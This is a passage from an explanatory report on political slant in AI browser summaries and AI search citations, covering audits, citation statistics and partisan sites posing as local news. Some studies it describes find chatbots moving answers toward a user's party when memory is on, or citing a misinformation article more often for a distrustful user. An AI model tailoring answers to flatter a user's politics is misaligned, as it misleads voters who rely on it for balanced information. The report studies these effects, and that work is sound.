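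The summarisers may be reacting to the outlet's name, as the models did in Park and Kim's experiments. Xia and colleagues also suggest that the articles may differ in ways the labels don't capture.

Judge error would produce the same pattern even if the browsers did not change the slant. Right-leaning articles are more common at Fox News than at Reuters, so when the judge labels a Fox article neutral, it is more likely to have missed some slant. If it then labels the summary correctly, the browser appears to have added slant that was already in the article. Likewise, a right-leaning label on a CNN article is more likely to be wrong, and if the judge then labels the summary correctly, the browser appears to have reduced the slant. The audit cannot separate judge error from a real effect of the browsers. Running the same articles through the browsers with the outlet's name removed would show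 whether the name affects the summaries.

### Nicknames and slurs

No large audit appears to have counted nicknames or slurs separately. The closest measure in the browser audit is negativity, as scored by a smaller trained classifier. Negative text there includes insults and derision, but also sadness, fear and strong criticism. The summaries of 35% of negative articles were no longer negative, but this figure is a poor measure of whether insults survive. A summary of the Lind article could drop "Tax-and-Spend Tara" and still count as negative because it mentions the expected layoffs.

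The share of pejorative labels that survive summarising could therefore be well above or below 69%. Anger falls steeply, which suggests that browsers drop much of the abuse, but models tend to copy words attached to a name, which suggests that they keep many nicknames. Anyone counting these labels will need to separate a reporter's own use of a nickname from a quotation.

### Why other studies reach different conclusions

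Xia and colleagues cite a 2026 study of chatbots by Savgira, Kreiss and Hosseinmardi that also found less ideological slant in summaries than in the original news. Other researchers seem to conclude the opposite, but much of the disagreement is about what to compare a summary with.

Suppose an article scores 6 on a scale where 0 is neutral and 10 is strongly right-leaning. A model's summary scores 4 and a human editor's scores 2. The model's summary is less slanted than the article, more slanted than the editor's, and right-leaning relative to neutral. A study could correctly report any of these results, depending on what it compares the summary with.

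Researchers who use the same baseline can still disagree about which result is good. Kennedy and colleagues call the drift of summaries toward the centre "center-collapse" and treat it as a failure, perhaps a side effect of overcautious safety training. Liscio and colleagues also consider the loss of moral framing a fault. Xia and colleagues mostly present the same kind of change as an improvement, although they acknowledge that readers can learn from a journalist's tone how important or urgent something is.

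The Frame In, Frame Out benchmark compares models with human writers, so the high framing rates it reports for larger models don't conflict with the browser audit. A model could tone down an article considerably and still frame it more than a human writer would.

The best-known finding of liberal bias in summaries used a midpoint that the models created themselves. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, collected 20,344 news articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models summarised each article three times: once with no political instruction, once from a pro-Democratic viewpoint and once from a pro-Republican one. The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the default summaries from the partisan ones, and subtracted one accuracy from the other:

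*polarisation index = accuracy for Democratic versus default − accuracy for Republican versus default*

If a classifier can tell the default summaries from the Democratic versions 55% of the time and from the Republican versions 60% of the time, the index is −5 points. A negative score means the default summaries are closer to the Democratic versions, because the two are harder to tell apart. The average was −2.8 points. The largest gap was −9.5, for Google's PaLM 2 on guns, while the model Vicuna averaged almost zero.

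In the 2025 version of their paper, Vijay and colleagues give the example of a story about hoax calls reporting shootings at several New Mexico schools. A default summary argued that the incidents showed an urgent need for gun control, which looks like introduced slant. But the index can't distinguish introduced slant from slant carried over from the articles, because nobody measured how slanted the articles were. If they leaned Democratic, a faithful summary would too. The index would also be negative if the models exaggerated more in their Republican versions than in their Democratic ones. The models are now mainly of historical interest, since three of the four were small open models from 2023 and the other, PaLM 2, is equally old.

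Where the midpoint lies also depends on who is judging. In *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (2026), three models classified the BBC's coverage of Israel and Palestine from before the war between Israel and Hamas. BERT labelled 40% of it right-leaning, DeepSeek labelled 41% left-leaning and Gemini labelled 89% neutral. One model could therefore rate a summary as balanced when another rates it as slanted. Researchers at UCLA are studying how AI summaries change the political lean, framing and facts of news on this conflict, and plan to survey readers on whether the summaries alter their perception of antisemitism and Islamophobia. They have published their aims but no results. Surveys would help because readers could report what they took from a summary.

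Researchers can also measure slant against the author's own position. Besides testing Grok, Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models to improve social media posts while preserving their voice and meaning. Classifiers scored each post from 0 (against the topic) to 1 (in favour) before and after editing. The edits shifted the opinions expressed in consistent directions. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), an account of the study, lists gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism among the positions that gained support, and atheism and the death penalty among those that lost it. The direction of the shift often matched the opinion a model expressed when asked directly, but the correlation was moderate (0.41), and on atheism the two were opposed.

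Rewriting a post is a different task from summarising an article, and eight of the nine models were fairly small open ones. Still, the researchers' simplified description of AI editing helps to reconcile the various findings:

*edited position = m × original position + (1 − m) × the model's neutral point*

Here m is the share of the original position that survives. Suppose that m is 0.7 and the model's neutral point is −0.1, slightly left of centre on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A left-leaning article at −0.5 gets a summary at −0.38, a right-leaning one at 0.5 gets a summary at 0.32, and a neutral one at 0 gets a summary at −0.03. This mechanism tones down both sides, tones down the right more, and adds a little left-leaning slant to neutral articles. An auditor could truthfully report any of these three effects. Edge's treatment of right-leaning articles roughly fits the formula,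 though the cause may be different.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled what happens when people keep reading and reacting to each other's edited posts. If everyone gives their own starting opinion a weight of λ and people influence each other equally, the average opinion eventually shifts by a multiple of the model's initial effect:

*long-run shift = (1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)] × initial shift*

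With λ at 0.3 and m at 0.9, the long-run shift is 1.9 times the initial shift. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, it reached 8.9 times the initial shift in the most extreme case. These results come from a model of opinion, not observations of people. They also apply less to browser summaries, which usually go to one reader and do not circulate.

AI can make opinions sound stronger as well as weaker. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) had models write an argument from one of five positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", then had the same model identify the position from the argument. Across 112 debate topics, GPT-5.4 identified the two strong positions correctly at least 98% of the time. It identified plain "agree" and "disagree" correctly only about 14% of the time, usually because it read them as the stronger version. Asking it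 to check its work and reason for longer helped, but moderate opinions still tended to come out as strong ones.

The results probably differ from the browser audit's because the task was different. These models had no article to condense, and a short argument for one side tends to sound firm whatever the instructions. But much of what browsers summarise is partly written by AI. If a columnist with a mild opinion uses a model to draft a column, the draft may be more slanted than the columnist is. A browser could then tone the column down, which would count as attenuation, and still produce a summary more slanted than what the columnist meant to say.

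## Which sources do AI search tools draw on, and do those sources lean?

An AI search system finds its own pages, whereas a browser summarises the page the user has open. The system can summarise each page faithfully and still give a lopsided answer if most of the pages favour the same side. US studies have mostly found that the news outlets these systems cite lean left on average, but so do the outlets in ordinary Google and Bing results. It is less clear how much slant reaches the answers, because most of the evidence comes from counting citations and looking up the outlets' ratings.

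### From the question to the citations

Suppose a voter asks an AI search system what Governor Lind's levy will do. The system makes four choices in producing its answer, and each can favour a side.

| Stage | Choice | Possible tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | The model turns the question into one or more web searches. | It searches for "Lind levy job losses" but not "Lind levy rural hospitals". |
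| Receiving results | A search engine returns a ranked list of pages. | Opponents of the levy have published more pages about it. |
| Reading | The model opens some of the pages. | It opens two columns against the levy and none for it. |
| Citing | The model names some pages in its answer. | It reads both sides but cites only one. |

Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) traced this process in *Inside AI's election news diet* for the newsletter Free Systems. On each of the 18 days before the November 2026 US midterms, they asked five AI models the same open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races, recording more than 15,750 answers.

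The models searched for different things. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and focused on the candidates' positions, while Grok looked up the candidates, the issues and how to vote. None of these search patterns favours a party in itself, but a search for polls will mostly find pages about who is winning, and a search for positions will probably find more of the campaigns' own language.

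The user's phrasing also affects what a system finds. Webson and colleagues had warned that a loaded query could bring up pages that share its politics, but *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) tested ordinary search engines and found that right-leaning queries brought up more left-leaning content. This may be because left-leaning outlets write a lot about their opponents. A question about Lind's "job-killing levy" might therefore bring up articles rebutting the phrase as well as articles using it. The study also found that Bing and DuckDuckGo returned more right-leaning sources than Google.

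Even trivial changes in a query's wording can change the sources. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) compared Google Search, Gemini 2.5 Flash and AI Overviews (the summaries Google places above its search results). They made small edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's", and measured how similar the lists of sources were on a scale from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical).

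| System | Same query twice | After a small edit |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| AI Overviews | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The more the sources changed, the more the text of the answer changed (a correlation of 0.62 for AI Overviews and 0.55 for Gemini). Two voters who type almost the same question can get different sources and summaries.

Publishers influence the second stage by deciding who may use their pages. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers that Gemini never cited in their main test, including the New York Times, CNN, the BBC and Reuters. All of them block Google-Extended, the crawler setting that lets a website keep its content out of Gemini. AI Overviews can still use pages from websites that block Google-Extended, but it cited them less often than Google Search did. If outlets on one side of politics block AI companies more often,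 the remaining pages will lean the other way, but the researchers did not test for that.

Outsiders can see very little of what AI search tools read before answering. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) compared the websites that models visited with those they cited. Perplexity's Sonar visited a median of 10 sites per answer and left many of them uncited. Gemini gave no citations in 92% of its answers. GPT-4o's logs matched its citations almost perfectly, but apparently only because the logs omitted pages it had read but not cited.

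### Choosing from the same ten results

To isolate the citing stage, Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, gave six recent OpenAI and Anthropic models a search tool with fixed results. For each of five questions about the 2026 midterms, the tool returned the same ten articles in varying order. Three came from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones and three from right-leaning ones, according to AllSides. The tenth promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. Hagar then scored the first three articles that each answer cited:

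*balance = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) ÷ number of articles counted*

All six models had negative scores, from −0.10 for Claude Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. A score of −0.36 over three citations means about one more left-leaning than right-leaning article per answer. The search engine can't explain this, because every model received the same list. The models may favor left-leaning publishers, or the left-leaning articles may have answered the questions better. Hagar balanced the lists by publisher, not by how useful each article was, and with only five questions, a few good articles could affect the result.

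The experiment also tested memory, the notes that many AI products keep about a user. Adding the note "The user identifies as a Republican" moved the balance 0.125 to the right, which is like replacing a left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in about one in five answers. The equivalent note about a Democrat moved it 0.035 to the left, too little to rule out chance. The effects may differ because the citations already leaned left. A note that the user liked a publisher had a much larger effect, making that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three citations.

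Another note described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. This note moved citations to the right by 0.123 and made models cite the misinformation article more often. Claude Opus 5.5 cited the article in 54% of answers, up from 24% without the note, while the three OpenAI models never cited it. A model can cite such an article to rebut it, so these figures measure exposure, not endorsement. They also mean that two people who ask the same question can get sources with different politics, even when the search results are the same.

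### The outlets behind 366,000 citations

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) is the most detailed study of news citations in real use. It used data from a website where people put questions to two AI search models at once and picked the better answer. Between March and May 2025, 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity gave more than 65,000 answers containing 366,087 citations, about 9% of them to news outlets.

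Yang rated each outlet's politics by who shared it on Twitter, using scores from an existing dataset of more than 1.5 million users matched to their voter registrations. The scores run from −1 (shared mostly by Democrats) to +1 (shared mostly by Republicans). Yang counted outlets below −0.33 as left-leaning, those above 0.33 as right-leaning and the rest as centre. For quality, Yang used a score from 0 to 1 that combines ratings from several organisations and fact-checkers, and counted outlets above 0.5 as high-quality.

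| Share of news citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Centre | 85.2% | 72.8% | 75.2% |
| Right-leaning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| High quality | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| From the 20 most-cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |

(The paper's text gives the centre shares for Google and Perplexity the other way round, but the columns add up to 100% only in this order.)

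OpenAI's models relied heavily on a few outlets, with 22.8% of their news citations going to Reuters and 12.2% to the Associated Press. Yang also measured concentration with the Gini index:

*Gini index = average difference between two outlets' citation counts ÷ (2 × average citation count)*

The index is 0 if every outlet gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a single outlet gets them all. OpenAI scored 0.83, Perplexity 0.77 and Google 0.69. Perplexity scored higher than Google, even though its top 20 outlets got a smaller share of its citations, because it also cited hundreds of outlets only once or twice.

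Left-leaning outlets received roughly 20 to 50 times as many citations as right-leaning ones, depending on the provider, but most citations went to centrist outlets. The size of the centre depends on Yang's cutoffs, which place CNN and the New York Times there, although Xia and colleagues classed both as left-leaning in their browser audit. The audience scores are based on which Americans share an outlet, and this produces some odd results. Le Monde, the Chinese portal Sina and Know Your Meme, a website about internet jokes, all count as left-leaning.

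Most of the questions were about subjects such as technology, sport and entertainment, so the table is a weak guide to what someone asking about a levy or an election would get. Yang expected political questions to bring up more politically charged sources, but found no significant sign of this for questions about the news.

People using the website did not seem to mind the imbalance. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, neither the politics nor the quality of the outlets had a significant effect on which answer they preferred. They tended to choose the longer answer. A company that trains its models on such preferences would therefore face little pressure from them to balance its sources.

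### Is the lean specific to AI?

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, ran 55,936 queries through six AI search tools, Google and Bing. They measured political lean using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which place outlets between −10 (left) and +10 (right). The average and median source ratings were left of zero for all eight, so the lean is not specific to AI. AI tools may get it from ordinary search engines, since many rely on them for results.

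However, 37% of the web domains in the study appeared only in AI answers, perhaps because AI tools split a question into several narrower searches. AI answers cited 4.3 pages on average, compared with 10.3 in ordinary results, which gives each outlet more weight. Of the rated domains that Gemini cited, 6.4% were on the far left. Grok had the smallest share of answers whose sources averaged exactly zero, at 16%, but this figure doesn't show which way its other answers leaned.

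The sources that AI search tools cite can also lean right. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined a system answering questions in Iceland and found that 57% of its matched news citations went to outlets with right-leaning audiences. A fixed left-leaning bias in the model would not obviously produce that result. The lean probably depends partly on which outlets in each country publish the most, rank highly in search and let AI companies use their pages.

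A preference for reliable outlets could also create a political lean. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that GPT models checking political claims tended to cite sources that were both left-leaning and highly rated for credibility. If raters give right-leaning outlets lower scores on average, a system that selects for credibility will cite fewer of them. People may disagree about whether that reflects good judgement or biased ratings.

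### Political questions

Grossman and colleagues asked Google what each current member of the US Congress, and each runner-up from the last election, was known for. AI Overviews appeared for 93.8% of these questions, compared with 51.5% of a representative set of real searches. The researchers used Media Bias/Fact Check to rate the sources and classed those with medium or low credibility as questionable.

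| System | Questionable credibility | Of which low |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 10.6% | 0.2% |
| AI Overviews | 11.4% | 0.5% |
| Gemini | 15.0% | 0.6% |

Nearly all the questionable sources had a medium rating, and only about half of all sources had any rating. The 0.8-point difference between Google Search and AI Overviews could easily disappear if someone rated the unrated sources. Gemini's larger gap is more believable because Gemini also relied more on Fandom, which hosts fan-written wikis, and Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. Both AI systems cited government websites such as congress.gov less often than Google Search did. Low credibility is not the same as slant, so these figures don't show which party benefits.

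The researchers also tried 1,000 debate questions, such as whether immigration laws should be reformed. About a third of the AI Overviews (33.4%) opened with an answer for or against, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's responses. The study does not show whether the stance came from the sources or from the model.

In the Senate study, Miyazaki and Thompson found that most pairs of models shared fewer than one in ten sources when answering the same question on the same day. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth to candidates' campaign websites. More than half of Claude's went to news, and it almost never cited government or campaign pages. The news outlet cited most was the Associated Press for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the New York Times for Grok. Some models cited Kalshi, a website where people bet on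 events, more often than any poll aggregator.

An audit of one AI search tool is therefore weak evidence about another. The mix of sources also affects what kind of slant can carry over into answers. Campaign websites are openly one-sided, so a model that cites both candidates' websites equally still has to deal with loaded terms from both. Wikipedia, by contrast, has a policy of neutral wording. It accounted for 12.3% of the 3,481 links in States United's *AI and Elections*, a test of AI answers to voters' questions.

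AI wrote some of the pages that AI search tools cite. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) ran the text of cited pages through a detector called Pangram, which flagged 11.1% of the sources for US political questions as AI-generated. The share was about 22% for Copilot, 9% for Gemini and 5% each for ChatGPT and Perplexity. These are probably underestimates, because the researchers could not retrieve every page and Pangram missed 31% of articles from websites known for AI-written news. The audit did not measure slant, but the model that wrote a page may already have changed the slant of the original reporting.

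### Citations as evidence of influence

A model can cite a page that had no effect on its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that answers from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a document that agrees. The citation is correct, but the answer would have been the same without the document. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, estimate that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful in this sense on questions based on Wikipedia. Training search agents to give correct answers did not lower the rate. The rate may be lower for questions about a recent Senate vote, which the training data can't include.

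A single source can also shape an answer that cites several. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues searched for the winner and got an AI Overview that named Paul. Only one of its several cited sources, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, contained that claim. A count of citations would give that post the same weight as the others.

The outlet ratings are another weak point, because they are only a rough guide to any one article. In BASIL, the annotator rated only half of the Fox News articles as right-leaning. A single rating is even less useful for Yahoo, which republishes articles from many other outlets. Rating each article separately helps, but has its own problems. *Media Bias Detector* (2025), which uses a language model to label articles, found that the model associated climate change with Democrats and crime with Republicans,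 whatever the article argued.

Raters also disagree about where the centre is. The fact-checking website PolitiFact has an audience score of about −0.3, which is left of zero but would count as centre under Yang's cut-off. Republican politicians have accused NewsGuard, one of the organisations behind Yang's quality scores, of marking down conservative outlets, which NewsGuard denies.

A lopsided list of sources doesn't prove that an answer is slanted. An answer about the Lind levy could cite four left-leaning newspapers for the date and result of the vote without favouring either side. Another could cite nine centrist outlets but take its only disputed claim from a tenth page, such as a partisan site posing as local news.

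## Does partisan source material shape the answers that AI search gives?

Partisan pages sometimes shape AI search answers, but researchers have documented citations of these pages much better than their influence. Most audits count how often a chatbot links to partisan sites, and few compare the answers with the cited pages to see whether any slant carried over.

### The Kalamazoo Beacon

In October 2026 the US public radio network NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, credited him with the most detailed published plan, and linked to a website called the Kalamazoo Beacon.

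The Beacon says it reports on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), NPR found that the site had published 16 stories, all about McCann. The Beacon is one of ten sites that pose as local news outlets and each promote one Democrat in a competitive House race. The security firm VisionHeight linked the ten to a group of 37 sites, which mostly promote Democrats but also promote a few nonpartisan candidates, such as judges. Someone set up all 37 on September 15 and registered all but one of them within eight minutes. NPR could not find out who. The Democratic Party's House campaign committee denied involvement, and McCann did not respond.

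The Beacon's material probably reached the answer like this:

1. The operator published articles about McCann's policies and labelled them as news in the site's code. Many articles in the network are written as questions and answers, which may make them easy to match to a voter's question.
2. The operator explicitly let AI companies' crawlers read the site and added an llms.txt file, which lists its articles in plain text. Most websites have no such file.
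3. ChatGPT searched for material on the race and found the Beacon, perhaps because few other pages covered the candidates' views on affordability.
4. ChatGPT compared the candidates using what it had found, ranked McCann first and gave the Beacon as its evidence.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the formatting helped. The ranking may even have been accurate, since a site that writes about only one candidate will supply plenty of detail about him. If so, this is selection slant, which a fact-check would not catch. The phrase about the most detailed plan could have come from the Beacon, which would make it carry-over, or ChatGPT could have drawn the comparison itself from a lopsided set of pages.

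NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, once each, and 19 of the answers cited the network. NPR was looking for these sites, so this isn't an estimate of how often ordinary election questions lead to them. After OpenAI responded to the findings, NPR ran one query five more times. ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time, but only some of the answers described McCann's plan as the most detailed.

### Citation, carry-over and disclosure

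Suppose opponents of Governor Lind's levy secretly run a website called the Capital Courier. An AI search system might use the site in several ways.

| Answer | Cites the site | Repeats its argument | Tells the reader who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senate passed the levy, 31 to 29 (Capital Courier). | Yes | No | No |
| The levy will cost jobs (Capital Courier). | Yes | Yes | No |
| The levy will cost jobs, according to the Capital Courier, a site run by its opponents. | Yes | Yes, with attribution | Yes |
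| The levy will cost jobs. | No | Yes | No |

A count of citations treats the first three answers as equivalent and misses the fourth.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, audited how often chatbots cite partisan sites and disclose that they are partisan. Its analysts published the audit in Politico on September 25, 2026, under a headline about "pink slime", a common name for partisan sites that pose as local news. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that the analysts tested seven chatbots with election prompts involving twelve such sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

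The percentages imply that each chatbot gave 24 answers.

| Chatbot | Share citing a partisan site | Answers out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% | 17 |
| Copilot | 54.2% | 13 |
| Perplexity | 54.2% | 13 |
| Claude | 50.0% | 12 |
| Gemini | 41.7% | 10 |
| Meta AI | 37.5% | 9 |
| Grok | 29.2% | 7 |

Copilot and Claude differ by only one answer, so most of this ranking could easily change in a repeat test. The ten-answer gap between ChatGPT and Grok is harder to explain by chance.

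Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. Those shares add up to exactly 48.2%, the share of answers that cited any partisan site, so apparently no answer cited sites from both sides. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, so the imbalance doesn't show that chatbots prefer left-leaning sites. If those networks had published three times as many relevant articles as the right-leaning ones, chatbots that treated both sides identically would produce roughly this result.

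In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source the chatbot named in the text itself. Influence seems most likely in these answers, but the published figures don't measure how often a site's claims or wording carried over into an answer. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Politico did not replicate the audit, though anyone with the answers could check the citation count.

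Allies of both parties run sites like these. In Alaska's Senate race, American Independent Media owned the Alaska Independent, and the Republican-aligned group One Nation owned the Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent, a local news outlet, identified both owners and had to explain that it had no connection with the similarly named Alaska Independent.

Partisan sites were posing as local newspapers before AI search existed. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, documented a network of nearly 1,300 sites called Metric Media and traced payments to organisations tied to conservative megadonors. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) identified at least 51 sites, with names like the Milwaukee Metro Times, that mixed local sport with political news slanted towards Democrats. Someone who visits such a site can notice that every political story favours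 the same party, but someone reading a chatbot's answer sees a single claim beside a name that sounds like a newspaper's.

### Tracing a claim back to its page

The best evidence that a page shaped an answer is a claim that the model is unlikely to have found anywhere else, such as an unusual error. Duncan and Schaul (2026), in *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, tested chatbots for the Washington Post and found that ChatGPT cited a tiny site called Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers about the election, and Copilot cited it in 75%. Ballot Brief's founder, Ben Torres Ezrick, uses AI agents to compile profiles of thousands of candidates. He built it as a one-stop guide for voters, so it is a different type of site from the Beacon.

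凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：一个几乎没人访问的网站，如何成为AI的信息来源？* (2026), a Chinese account of the investigation, reports that Ballot Brief wrongly credited Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office. Copilot repeated the error to the Post, and most likely got it from Ballot Brief.

A flattering claim on a partisan site could presumably reach an answer in the same way, but tracing it would be harder because the same talking point may also appear in campaign press releases and friendly newspapers. Researchers could find out whether the partisan page shaped the answer by asking the same question with and without that page in the search results. Hagar's method of giving every model a fixed list of articles would suit this test well.

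The EBU and BBC study of October 2025 came closer to measuring influence than most audits, because its journalists compared answers with the sources. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, most often with sourcing (31%). Opinion presented as fact and loaded words that were not in the source, the two problems closest to slant, each appeared in about 6% of answers. We can infer little from either rate about pages like the Beacon's, because the participating broadcasters' journalism is presumably less partisan.

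In May 2026, the evaluation company Forum AI published results from more than 3,100 questions about the news that it had put to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so more than half failed without one, but the combined figure doesn't show whether bias or poor sourcing was to blame. An answer that cites a weak page for a correct date could count the same as one that repeats a campaign's attack. The EBU and BBC results show that a combined rate can be much higher than the rate for slant.

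Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, looked for political slant in the subjects mentioned. Before the 2024 elections for the European Parliament and the US presidency, they used bots to ask four search engines, Copilot and ChatGPT neutral questions, and counted mentions of parties, politicians and issues. In the US, 83% of the issue mentions in Google's results were topics that matter more to Republican voters, or 62% when the economy was excluded. Bing's results were more balanced, and the mix of issues in Copilot's answers closely resembled Bing's.

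Copilot had live web access and, like Bing, belongs to Microsoft, so its resemblance to Bing is consistent with search results shaping answers. But the researchers collected only 77 US answers from the two chatbots, and their European results suggest another explanation. ChatGPT, which had no web access in the test, mentioned the radical right more than any other political group, and so did the search engines. Since ChatGPT couldn't use live search results, the similarity probably came from its training data. Copilot's resemblance to Bing might also come from training data. The researchers also counted criticism of a party the same as praise.

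### Evidence that chatbots can resist their sources

Six chatbots debunked foreign propaganda about three-quarters of the time in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026. NPR and NewsGuard wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each of 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread, and put all 30 questions to each chatbot. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed the premise or the sourcing accurately, and reached the right conclusion. All six chatbots rejected the premise of a leading question that asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled.

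The AI summaries above search results did worse. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. NPR also found that AI summaries failed to challenge a falsehood at all more often than ordinary search results did, while chatbots failed less often. This comparison favors ordinary search, because one accurate link on the first page counted as a success whether or not anyone would click it. Google disputed the method and said the questions were rare.

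AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines listed them, but the chatbots usually rejected the false claims. A chatbot can therefore cite a propaganda outlet without repeating its propaganda. Claude was a partial exception, since state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where it failed to reject a false claim. Those sources may have contributed to these failures, or some narratives may have had little other coverage, which would make state-aligned sources more common and the false claims harder to refute.

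The Beacon might succeed where Russian state media mostly failed, for several reasons. NewsGuard had already fact-checked all 15 narratives, so evidence against them was available, whereas a local House race gets much less coverage. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Praise for a candidate's detailed plan also isn't a false claim that a fact-checker can refute. The propaganda test shows that chatbots can reject false claims, but it is weaker evidence that they can notice when a source selects information that favors one side.

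Slant can also change while the sources stay much the same. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers describe an audit of 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. In the last days before the midterms, the users asked a set of political questions from their own accounts, sending each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two LLM judges, which were not told which answers had used memory, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

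ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing about the user changes, so the researchers subtracted that ordinary variation:

*memory effect = average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between answers in the same setting*

The effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. The researchers found no substantial differences in the sources or the tone. They think the slant came from what the answers emphasised.

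Moving towards the user's party can make an answer less partisan or more partisan. When a Republican in Ohio asked whom to vote for, the answer was rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. For a Democrat in Michigan, the rating went from 0 to −3, and the answer with memory recommended the Democratic candidate.

These results are preliminary, and they isolate the effect of memory. The audit can't show that partisan pages are harmless, because if all four answers to a question had relied on the same partisan page, its slant would have cancelled out in the comparison. The audit suggests that an AI company could remove partisan pages from its sources and its answers could still have some slant.

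### Rating, disclosing and filtering sources

Reliability labels give readers more information without changing the answer. NewsGuard's extension shows its ratings inside the chatbot, but only to subscribers. NewsGuard's audit is evidence that readers lack information about ownership, but it is not evidence that labels help them. New sites are also a problem for any rater. The Beacon was about five weeks old when NPR tested ChatGPT, and Grossman and colleagues could find credibility ratings for only about half of the sources in their study. A browser could warn readers about every unrated site, but that would also penalise honest new outlets.

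A chatbot could instead describe the source. When researchers in the propaganda test asked ChatGPT how many people had signed a petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president, it answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. This would also work for the Alaska Navigator, because reporters have identified its owner. Nobody could name the Beacon's owner, but ChatGPT could have mentioned that all of the site's stories were about one candidate. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR that the operators should disclose their funding or at least that the sites are linked; anonymous operators, however, have little reason to do so.

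Disclosure also has to be accurate and easy to find. When researchers asked Meta AI about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying in France illegally after medical treatment, it attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI did warn that it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, suggests asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again, which he says usually improves the answer. This takes little effort, but the reader has to be suspicious of the answer to try it.

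Filtering can remove slanted material before the model reads it. In early October, at least one of the 37 sites appeared on Google's first page of results, above the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. In NPR's tests on October 22 and 23, the sites did not appear on Google's first page or in its AI Overviews, and Gemini did not cite them. Google told NPR that it had detected a policy violation and taken "swift action". If Google acted before those tests, filtering probably explains much of the difference from ChatGPT. But NPR asked each question only once, and Gemini declined to answer seven of them. After the propaganda test, Microsoft made a narrower fix that stops Bing from generating AI summaries for the failed queries NPR shared, but doesn't cover other questions.

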